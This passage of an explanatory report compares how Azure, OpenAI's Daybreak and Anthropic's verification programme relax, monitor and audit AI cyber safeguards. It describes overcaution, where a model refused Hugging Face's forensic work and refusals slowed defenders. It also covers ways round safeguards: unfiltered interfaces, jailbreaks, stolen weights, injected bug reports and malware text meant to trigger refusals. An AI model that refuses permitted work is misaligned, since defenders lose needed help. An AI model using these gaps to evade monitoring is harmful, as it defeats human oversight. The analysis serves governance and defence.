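5. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it e-mails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the abuse is severe or continues.

The 30-day figure has become harder to confirm. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, pointed out that Microsoft had removed it from its privacy page, and a Microsoft employee replied that the limit still applied. A moderator gave the same figure in January 2026.

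It is also unclear how much text Microsoft keeps. According to the old privacy page, as Simon quoted it, Azure stored "all prompts and generated content". On the current page, Microsoft says that it selects a sample for review and stores prompts and responses for human reviewers, but it doesn't say whether it stores all of them. *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, describes storing only flagged samples. An investigator therefore can't count on Microsoft having a copy of a prompt that looked harmless at the time.

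### The case for not storing prompts

Prompts often contain information about people who never agreed to share it with a cloud company. The witness in the law firm's statement, for example, spoke to a lawyer. *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* (Lesson, 2026) describes a customer whose platform handled property appraisals containing names, addresses and financial details. The platform had promised its own customers that nobody would keep the text.

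Every stored copy creates risks that the customer can't fully control. A thief could steal it, a court could order Microsoft to hand it over, or a reviewer could read it after it was flagged by mistake. IARDC, the agency that regulates lawyers in Illinois, warns in a guide to generative AI that cloud systems shared by many customers increase the risk of one customer's data leaking to another. It considers isolated systems more suitable for highly sensitive data.

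Microsoft limits these risks. It separates the stored text by customer and keeps it in the customer's chosen geography. Reviewers can look up only text that was flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval and a secure workstation. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. These are serious precautions, but they don't give a law firm the right to show a confidential document to outside reviewers. Microsoft accepts this as a reason to apply for modified monitoring.

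Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review, which makes sense because people handle the cases that are hardest to classify automatically. A classifier can confuse a novelist's violent scene with a real threat, so without a reviewer Microsoft is more likely to miss the threat or accuse the novelist.

### What remains after approval

Under the approved arrangement, which Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring, the company stops storing prompts and responses for abuse monitoring and stops human review of them. It may still review them automatically as they pass through, and it can limit or suspend a customer if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on.

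Suppose Microsoft warns the law firm about something an employee typed last week. Microsoft hasn't kept the text, so if the firm hasn't either, nobody can check whether the warning was right.

Other parts of Azure may still store prompts. Some features save conversations or uploaded files for a program to use later, although the customer can delete this data. Preview features, which Microsoft has released for trial, can have different rules. Under the preview terms, Microsoft may store data to look for abuse, and its employees may review flagged text unless the feature's documentation rules this out. A customer that wants no prompts stored has to check each feature it uses.

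People who answer questions for Microsoft have disagreed about whether retention can be shortened. In the thread that Lesson started, one moderator said that Microsoft offered no way to reduce retention below the documented period. Two days later, a volunteer moderator replied that modified abuse monitoring does this for approved customers, which matches Microsoft's documentation.

### Filters and monitoring in combination

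One customer can hold both approvals. Microsoft invites eligible customers to apply for modified guardrails "and/or" modified abuse monitoring, and doesn't say they must keep one safeguard to switch off the other. Anthropic, by contrast, ties its relaxed cyber safeguards to data retention.

In the table, "filters off" means the customer has turned off the filters for all four main categories, for both prompts and responses. The model may still refuse a request in any of the table's four cases, and other filters, such as the one for jailbreaks, stay on unless the customer turns them off too.

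| Filters | Monitoring | What Azure blocks | What Microsoft stores for monitoring | Who could reconstruct an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Harmful text at or above the threshold | Prompts and responses for possible human review, for up to 30 days | Microsoft, if it still has the text, and the customer, if it kept logs |
| Off | On | Nothing in the four main categories | The same | The same |
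| On | Modified | Harmful text at or above the threshold | Nothing | Only the customer, if it kept logs |
| Off | Modified | Nothing in the four main categories | Nothing | Only the customer, if it kept logs |

Suppose an employee of the law firm uses the assistant to write threats to a witness, and the witness complains three weeks later. With both safeguards on, the filter may have blocked the worst drafts, and Microsoft may still hold flagged text that shows what the employee asked for, though that copy should be gone after 30 days.

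If the firm has turned off only the filters, more threats get through, but Microsoft may still notice the pattern and have some of the text. However, Microsoft's monitoring relies on classifiers, and its description of the monitoring doesn't make clear whether they keep running when the customer turns the filters off. The firm could avoid this uncertainty by choosing "annotate only", which keeps the classifiers running and returns their ratings to the firm's software.

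If the firm has kept the filters but stopped the storage, the filters may still block the threats, but Microsoft has no text to hand over, since it doesn't store prompts or responses for filtering either. When a filter blocks a prompt, the program gets an error that can include the category and severity, and the firm should save that error. A reader who commented on Agustinmantaras's post had turned on logging in Azure but couldn't find an entry for a blocked prompt, although the error rated the prompt as medium severity for violence.

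With both safeguards off, the firm's own logs are the only evidence of what the employee wrote. The firm might have good reasons for both approvals, since it handles descriptions of violence and those descriptions are confidential. But it should keep its own protected record of prompts and responses and strictly limit who can read it. It could use Microsoft Purview, a data-governance product that Microsoft can connect to Foundry to store prompts and responses for the customer's audits. Storing the text brings back some of the privacy risk, but the firm decides who sees it.

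### Checking whether storage is off

A customer can check whether Microsoft is storing prompts for abuse monitoring. If storage is off, the technical description of the customer's Foundry resource, available in the Azure portal or through a command, includes a `ContentLogging` property set to `false`. The property is absent if storage is on.

This works well for a privacy auditor, who can save the word `false` as evidence that storage is off. A safety auditor confirming that storage is on has to rely on an empty result, which can have other causes. The volunteer moderator in the thread that Lesson started suggested a command that searches the description for `ContentLogging` and returns only its value. With that command, an auditor who misspells the property's name gets the same empty result as one whose customer has storage on.

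It is safer to save the full list of properties, with the date and the resource name, and to run the same command on a resource where storage is known to be off. Microsoft could fix the problem by always showing the property, with the value `true` when storage is on. Even then, the property would show only the current state, so an auditor couldn't tell whether storage was off last month.

### Records of guardrail changes

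Azure treats each guardrail as a resource that belongs to the customer's account. Its activity log normally records who created, changed or deleted a resource and when, so it should show that someone edited a guardrail. Microsoft doesn't say in its guardrail instructions whether the log also includes the old and new thresholds. Customers should check this before they rely on the log, because an investigator can't tell from a record of the edit alone whether the filter became stricter or looser.

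The activity log doesn't record when a program uses the `x-policy-id` header to select a different guardrail for one request, because doing so doesn't change any resource. The customer has to log the header.

Azure also has policies that check whether an organisation's models meet its minimum standards. Administrators can see which models break a policy and which filters are off in the compliance section of Foundry. The administrator who writes a policy can exempt particular models, such as those in a test environment, or delete the policy.

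Azure's built-in policies for content filtering are weaker than Amazon's central enforcement. Microsoft lists four, all still in preview. It describes three of them as mandating minimum levels of filtering, but they can only report a violation or do nothing. An administrator learns of a violation after a scan and then has to fix it. A separate Azure policy can block the deployment of models that the organisation hasn't approved.

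The policies also check the guardrail assigned to a deployed model. But a program can override that guardrail in a request, and an agent can replace it with another, so a model that passes the check may still handle some requests with weaker filters.

### Catalogue models with a simple off switch

Microsoft's approval process doesn't cover every model on Azure. Foundry also has a catalogue of models that customers can run on serverless endpoints, where Microsoft manages the computers. *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, a Microsoft guide for the older version of the Foundry portal, says customers can turn off filtering when they first deploy a language model on such an endpoint, or later with a toggle on the deployment's details page. The guide mentions no application or approval.

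The filter is on by default, but it works only when a program calls the model through the Model Inference API. A programmer who uses any other interface bypasses the filter without changing the toggle, and the text goes unfiltered unless the customer sets up its own filter.

The guide's title is confusing because "Models sold by Azure" is also Microsoft's name for the models whose filters customers can't turn off without approval. An auditor can't tell from a model's name whether the approval rules apply, since Microsoft sells some of Meta's Llama models under those rules. The auditor has to find out how the customer deployed the model and which interface the customer's programs use. A customer that fails to get approval for an OpenAI model may be able to switch to a catalogue model and turn off the filter the same day.

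## OpenAI Daybreak: a switch for reduced cyber refusals on each request

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for people and organisations that do defensive cybersecurity work. Those OpenAI approves can use reduced refusals, a mode that blocks fewer requests about hacking and software flaws. Even after approval, the standard safeguards stay on until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. On newer models, whoever sends a request must also ask for Daybreak in it. Microsoft, by contrast, gives approved Azure customers free control over its filters.

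OpenAI first called the Daybreak programme Trusted Access for Cyber and still uses both names. In August 2026 it introduced two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Red is for authorised attacks, such as penetration tests, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points.

### What reduced refusals change

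According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the blocks that OpenAI's classifiers place on general-purpose models but keeps the models' trained refusals. OpenAI also offers Red customers specialised models trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With standard safeguards, OpenAI either flagged the chat or the model offered something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model built a vulnerable demonstration server and an exploit that worked on it. Defenders can run the exploit before and after a patch, which is the most direct way to see whether the patch works.

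The next request was to run the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, wrote a program to do it.

In the same May 2026 post, OpenAI said that its safeguards would still block password theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a hacked computer or keeping access to it. Some classifiers also stay on, and OpenAI warns approved customers that its systems may still block, slow or reroute a request before the model answers. The claim that Blue "removes those guardrails" is therefore too strong.

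The table gives the rules for each model on 30 November 2026, as OpenAI stated them that day.

| Model | Daybreak off or not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, but reduced refusals if the organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
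| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber requires extra approval because of its abilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates it Critical on the Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous capabilities, and GPT-5.6 Cyber one level lower, at High.

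### From application to request

Suppose a bank's security team wants to test its servers for newly published flaws. The bank fills in a form and proves to Persona, an identity-verification company, that it is a genuine business. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides whether the bank may use Blue, Red or both, as its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

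For programs that call OpenAI's models directly, an owner of the bank's API organisation (its account for such programs) must next enable a tier for a named project. The project's manager can't do this. OpenAI won't enable Daybreak in an organisation's default project. This is a useful precaution because a forgotten script is probably most likely to run there. The team's program must then use a key from the enabled project.

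A separate setting controls Daybreak for staff who sign in to ChatGPT or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A workspace owner can enable Daybreak for particular roles, and OpenAI recommends leaving it off in the workspace default. Enabling it for a project doesn't enable it for these staff, or vice versa.

Changes take up to about 15 minutes to reach a project and about 10 to reach a workspace. OpenAI doesn't say that switching Daybreak off is faster than switching it on, so access may continue for several minutes after an owner discovers misuse and withdraws it.

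The last step is for the person or program making the request to turn Daybreak on. The Codex app has a toggle for this, which is off by default. In the command-line version, a user types `/daybreak` or puts `daybreak=true` in a command or in the configuration, according to OpenAI. A line in the configuration presumably applies to every later session until someone removes it, so the user would not be making a fresh decision for each request.

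### Identity checks, hardware keys and internal use

Individuals can normally get only Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and prove who they are. They also need a physical security key, a small device that confirms sign-ins and can't be copied over the internet. The key protects the owner's chats and helps keep intruders from using an approved defender's account to get reduced refusals. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements.

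A user who removes the key or turns off the account's extra security can lose approval. Restoring the settings doesn't restore approval, because OpenAI requires a new identity check and a new review of the application.

The identity checks have failed at least once. OpenAI found what it calls a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or for how long. The removals suggest that some people had reduced refusals without being properly verified.

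Organisations with Red must require their staff to log in through the company's own system (single sign-on). By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has listed. A thief who copied the bank's key would then have to send requests from inside the bank's network.

OpenAI allows Daybreak only for a customer's own security work, on systems the customer owns or has permission to test. The bank may not connect it to a chatbot for its account holders or resell access. This rule depends largely on the bank's honesty, because a request an outsider typed into a bank program would arrive with the same key as one from the security team.

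Security companies have an approved exception. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* describes a partner programme, launched in June 2026, that lets selected vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products for their customers. A company that buys such a product may therefore get reduced refusals without itself applying to OpenAI.

### When a request names no level

Programs select a level through the `access_programs.cyber` field in the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers. The field can be set to `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. Setting it to `daybreak_red` doesn't switch the program to a specialised model. The program has to request that model by name.

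OpenAI has changed what happens when programmers leave the field out. On earlier models that support Daybreak, the request got the highest tier available to it. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets standard safeguards, according to a short OpenAI note about the API. The new default is fail-safe, because forgetting the field can no longer reduce the safeguards.

The bank might have two old scripts in a project with Red enabled, neither of which sets the field. The security team's script runs every night, reads about new flaws and asks the model for an exploit to try on a test server. It works with GPT-6 Sol because the old rule gives it reduced refusals. If a programmer changes the model to GPT-6.1 Terra, the script gets standard safeguards and the model starts refusing. The team then has to add the field, with a Daybreak level, to get reduced refusals again.

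The refusals are an inconvenience if somebody reads them. But if the script reports only whether an exploit succeeded, a night of refusals would look as if the server had withstood every attack. Anyone moving such a script to a newer model should check that it reports refusals separately.

The second script sorts bug reports from the public and doesn't need reduced refusals. With GPT-6 Sol it gets them anyway, because it runs in the same project. If an attacker hides a request for an exploit in a bug report, the classifiers are less likely to stop it. Nobody at the bank would notice the missing protection, since the script sorts ordinary reports just as well without it. With GPT-6.1 Terra, standard safeguards apply to this script unless a programmer asks for something else.

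The new rule therefore replaces a mistake that nobody sees with one that usually causes complaints. This is an improvement, but it doesn't apply to scripts that stay on older models. The bug-report script keeps its reduced refusals as long as it calls GPT-6 Sol and nobody sets the field to `standard`.

OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, part of its technical reference, has a more complicated account of the default. There, OpenAI assigns some models a cyber tier of their own:

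- A model with no tier uses standard safeguards.
- A Blue-tier model uses Blue if the project has permission, and otherwise usually falls back to standard safeguards.
- A Red-tier model uses Red, and the request fails with an error if the project lacks permission.

This fits the simpler account if GPT-6.1 Terra has no tier and GPT-6 Sol is Blue-tier, but the reference doesn't assign tiers to models by name. Setting the field in every request avoids this uncertainty.

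GPT-6.1 Terra always uses standard safeguards on Chat Completions, another of OpenAI's interfaces, so a script written for Chat Completions must move to the Responses API before the field can have any effect.

### Astra's rules changed in November

On 21 November 2026, OpenAI still kept standard safeguards on Astra for Blue users and said it was working on extending reduced refusals to them. By 30 November, Blue users whose workspace or API organisation had Red approval could get reduced refusals on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

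Suppose the bank has Red approval, and its workspace owner has given Red to four penetration testers and Blue to 60 developers. On 21 November, a developer who switched Daybreak on for Astra got standard safeguards. Under the rule of 30 November, the same developer with the same role and toggle gets reduced refusals, although the model's name is the same and nobody at the bank has changed a setting. The owner may have chosen Blue for the developers because it then left Astra's safeguards on.

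OpenAI's guides gave conflicting rules for Astra for a while. The troubleshooting guide on 28 November and the onboarding guide on 30 November still gave the old rule, while the overview gave the new one. OpenAI had last updated the first two around 19 November but had updated the overview within the hour, so the overview is the best evidence of the rule at the end of the month. A 16 November copy of the onboarding guide, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, has no rules for the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI added those rules a few days later.

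If a customer assessed in mid-November the risk of giving Blue to its developers, it would have to notice the change and reassess the risk two weeks later.

### What OpenAI's completion test measures

In August 2026, OpenAI published figures from an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measured how often OpenAI's models complied with requests about bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a computer, chaining exploits together and other advanced attacks. Each model ran at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

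| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

The difference between 1.5% and 95.0% doesn't measure the effect of the switch, because the model changes as well as the safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training, partly to make it refuse less. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes the result as the same underlying model now answering instead of declining, which is misleading because no setting turns one model into the other.

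The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol come closest to isolating the switch's effect, and they differ by only half a percentage point. In a test of 200 requests, that would mean Blue let through one more. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests or a margin of error, so the difference could be due to chance.

Blue's small effect in OpenAI's test is a poor guide to its effect on other requests. OpenAI built the test to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, and chose advanced attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol's own training makes it decline. Removing the classifiers makes little difference if the model then refuses. The React exploit is a better example of what Blue is for, since trusted access turned a block into a full answer, but one example can't show how often this happens. A fairer test would send many ordinary defensive requests and some malicious ones to the same model with Daybreak off and on,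 and count the useful and dangerous answers.

OpenAI also doesn't explain how it decided that a model had completed a request. A model could comply with every request and still write exploits that don't work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue also did best on a hard exploit-writing test under the test's standard limit of 300 turns.

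OpenAI used the specialised model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said that the model had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks. He is a partner whom OpenAI chose to quote, but the Chrome fix is evidence that doesn't rely on his account.

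### Monitoring customers who don't let OpenAI keep their prompts

OpenAI keeps checking for misuse after approving a customer. If suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily cut off access, and the customer's requests return an error labelled `cyber_policy`. A customer can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI suspend one person after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one careless employee could stop the bank's entire security team from using the model.

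This is harder with zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses. Customers have to arrange it separately from Daybreak approval. OpenAI's older checks for these customers look at each exchange alone, so they can miss an attack split into many innocent-looking questions.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a new system that examines related exchanges together. The text stays on computers that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems search the text for patterns of misuse and send OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the text, for example to appeal a suspension.

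OpenAI was still testing this with early customers in August 2026. By November, its onboarding guide listed it as a requirement for Red that generally applies to API projects with zero data retention. OpenAI's other Daybreak guides mention it only in connection with GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic instead requires business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

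Private Safety Processing has one advantage for the bank over Azure's modified monitoring, because the text still exists when an alert arrives and the bank can check whether the alert was right. But if the bank itself were misusing the model, or if the suspected employee ran the system that holds the text, OpenAI would know only the category and severity of the problem and would have to rely on the suspect for the details.

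### What administrators can see

An investigator at the bank would want to know who enabled Daybreak for a project and which requests then used it.

The bank may be able to answer the first part from the API platform's audit log. In an older help page, OpenAI describes the log as an unalterable record that covers new projects, project updates, changes to users' roles, and updates to the organisation's configuration. Enabling Daybreak changes a project's settings, so it may well appear there as a project update. OpenAI's description doesn't mention Daybreak or say whether an entry includes the old and new tier. The bank has to turn on audit logging first. It could then check by enabling Blue on a test project and looking at the log.

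The best record for a single request is the `access_programs` field in the Responses API's reply. The sample reply in OpenAI's *Cancel a response* shows this field as `null`. OpenAI uses `null` when a request named no level and fell back to standard safeguards, so the bank can tell such a request from one that explicitly asked for `standard`. The bank should save this field with each reply, along with the request. As with Gemini's thresholds, a log of requests alone isn't enough for old scripts that leave the level out.

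Under an earlier version of OpenAI's instructions, programs could select a Daybreak tier by calling the model `gpt-daybreak-blue` or `gpt-daybreak-red`, so a log of the model's name also showed the tier. Now the name is `gpt-6-sol` whether Daybreak is on or off. Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Daybreak to customers OpenAI has approved, still uses a separate name for GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue, so a Bedrock log that records the model should also show the tier.

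The bank can't reliably infer the setting from the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests testing it by asking for an exploit of the same React flaw, but warns that a refusal doesn't prove that Daybreak is off. Most requests are handled the same way in both modes, so an ordinary answer doesn't show that Daybreak is on.

Codex users can see in their settings whether they have Daybreak access, but not which past requests had the toggle on. *Cybersecurity checks* advises customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to keep their own audit logs, check each action against the approved scope, and block actions when no review is available. OpenAI also strongly encourages Daybreak customers to turn off Codex's full-access mode, in which the agent acts without asking.

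## Anthropic: relaxed cyber safeguards tied to workspaces and data retention

Anthropic also relaxes its cyber safeguards for approved customers. They switch access on for a whole workspace or role, whereas OpenAI's newer models need a Daybreak level in each request. Anthropic normally requires these customers to have their prompts and responses stored, so that it can look for misuse while the safeguards are weaker.

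### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same language model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small number of partners as Claude Mythos 5. The first partners were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both models have the same weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

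Like Anthropic's earlier classifiers, the cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity, and then a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked in Claude's own apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A program that calls Fable 5 through the main API gets a refusal with a category, unless the developer has opted in to having the older model answer.

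The classifiers block substantial cyber capability. In a test of writing exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On general harmful requests, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each gave harmless responses about 97% of the time, because both have the same trained refusals.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 is no more useful for cyberattacks than Opus 4.8. Its main evidence is that the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. But the flags came after an average of 27 turns, when Fable 5 had often already done a fair amount of work. Anthropic didn't publish Fable 5's own scores on its cyber tests, which would have shown how useful that work was.

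The protection that distinguishes Fable 5 from Mythos 5 is therefore separate from the weights. Anthropic can give a customer the stronger hacking abilities without retraining the model, and wrongly approving an application would give the applicant the same abilities. Anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the classifiers.

Users can also get past the safeguards with a jailbreak. Within hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found one that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the US government put export controls on both models in June, partly because of a report that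 users could bypass the safeguards. In late November, Anthropic listed Fable 5 as generally available.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the two models as having "identical model weights," with more permissive safeguards for vetted Mythos users.

### Three tiers of approval

Customers get the relaxed cyber safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program. It used to have one level of access, which covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers and added Mythos. The table follows Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

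| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

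In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. For example, a team with permission to test a power station's controls still may not use Claude to damage a turbine. The tiers change only the cyber safeguards, so the classifiers for biology stay on.

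Higher tiers have stricter requirements. An individual applying for Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their security work. A company applying for Red Team Access with its own testers must name the team and its lead, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of the team's skill and show that it has a real security programme, for example through a bug bounty that has paid outsiders for at least a year. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access.

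A late October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

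Approval covers only the customer's own security work. A consultancy that wants to test its clients' systems needs a separate approval for that service. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let outsiders prompt the model.

### Switching access on, and losing it

Most organisations still have to set up access after they are approved. In the Claude Console, where companies manage their use of the API, an administrator turns on an Access switch for a named workspace and adds the people who need it. The workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's security requirements. In Claude Enterprise, the subscription for large organisations, an owner assigns access to a custom role, since the built-in roles don't include it.

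Administrators can't turn on relaxed safeguards for the default workspace. Anthropic doesn't say why, but it advises companies to keep customer traffic in a separate workspace without relaxed safeguards. Like OpenAI's rule for default projects, the exclusion makes it less likely that a customer chatbot will run with relaxed safeguards by accident.

For Red Team and Specialized Access, every administrator of the organisation takes a seat, even one who never tests anything. Suppose a bank has 70 penetration testers and five administrators, filling its 75 Red Team Access seats. If it makes anyone else an administrator, every workspace loses access until the number comes back down to 75. Anthropic's wording suggests that this includes workspaces with only Defense Access. The rule is fail-safe, because a mistake turns the safeguards back on, but it could interrupt the bank's security team during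 an attack. A bank near the limit should tell whoever appoints administrators about the rule.

Team plans, for smaller organisations, are an exception. They can have only Defense Access, which turns on automatically for every user after approval. If a software company with 40 employees applies because two of them analyse malware, the other 38 also get the relaxed safeguards, and the company can't exclude them without an Enterprise plan or the Console.

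In October, access also applied automatically to every workspace for customers who use Anthropic's own platform through Amazon's or Google's cloud. By December, an administrator had to turn on the tier for each linked account.

Anthropic is also making credentials harder to steal and reuse. Defense Access will stop allowing API keys, the long passwords that programs use, on 15 December 2026. Until then, the keys must expire within seven days. For the two higher tiers, the Console instructions require API keys to be turned off, but the application checklist on the same page requires only that keys be replaced every seven days.

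Anthropic's instructions don't mention a log entry when an administrator turns the Access switch on or off. The Console shows how many workspaces are active, but an investigator would need to know which ones were active on the day of an incident. The model name won't always show which safeguards applied, because Opus 5.5 has the same name with standard and relaxed safeguards. A customer should log the workspace with each request and keep its own dated record of changes to the switch.

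### Data retention as a condition

Participants in the Cyber Verification Program must accept data retention unless Anthropic has exempted them. The 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos also applies outside the programme. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models it considers risky enough to need extra protection, the company may keep the text longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it.

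Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants to catch attacks spread over many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

Automated systems review the stored text first. Anthropic's staff can't normally read it, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so if, for example, the automated systems flag it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they access the text.

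On Amazon Bedrock, AWS enforces the retention rule by withholding the model. AWS's *Data retention* shows Fable 5 as "unavailable" until the customer changes the account's retention mode to `provider_data_share`. At first, the AWS console had no page for this setting, so customers had to change it through code and would not have turned on retention with an accidental click.

Since September 2026, Anthropic has let eligible organisations use Fable with zero data retention for a limited time. An organisation with this exemption can also join the Cyber Verification Program without retention, for internal use. The bank could then have relaxed safeguards while Anthropic keeps none of its text, much like an Azure customer with both approvals. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers and can withdraw the arrangement. But it says thieves have used stolen company credentials to misuse its models,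 and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. If someone stole a login from an exempt bank, Anthropic would have the same difficulty detecting the misuse.

The programme normally requires human review of flagged text, which Bedrock doesn't yet support. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if they have the exemption, so the only ones with relaxed safeguards are those whose text Anthropic doesn't require to be kept.

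### Customers' objections and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many large customers disliked the 30-day rule when Anthropic introduced it with Fable 5. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that adding another company that holds sensitive data meant notifying all their own customers and changing contracts. Many also had rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and wanted their own trained staff to do any human review.

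Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced on 1 September 2026. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the text. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company could use its own keys but let Anthropic store the records.

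Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can choose where to keep it, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. CX Today's headline saying that the requirement was dropped is therefore wrong.

Under the new system, the customer also has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If the bank's alert arrives on a Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday, an intruder gets two more days. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a warning or is itself the culprit. The bankers and executives it quotes in support helped design the system. They praise the custody of their data more than the quality of the detection, which none of them could yet have tested at scale.

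Anthropic aimed to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in autumn 2026. In early December, it said general availability was still to come, so the temporary exemptions were lasting longer than customers might have expected.

### Do the restrictions slow defenders more than attackers?

Many security professionals object to gating, which reserves a model's cyber abilities for approved users. *The safety penalty*, from the network company Cisco's security research arm, Talos, argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, while attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Luta Security, a consultancy, complains of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, some attackers put text in their malware meant to make a defender's model refuse to analyse it.

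Their best example is Hugging Face, whose usual cloud model refused to help with forensic work when the company investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights. Cisco Talos says this delayed the response but doesn't say by how much or name the model that refused. CTech adds that Hugging Face could keep credentials and evidence in-house by running GLM-5.2 on its own systems, so it had a second reason to switch.

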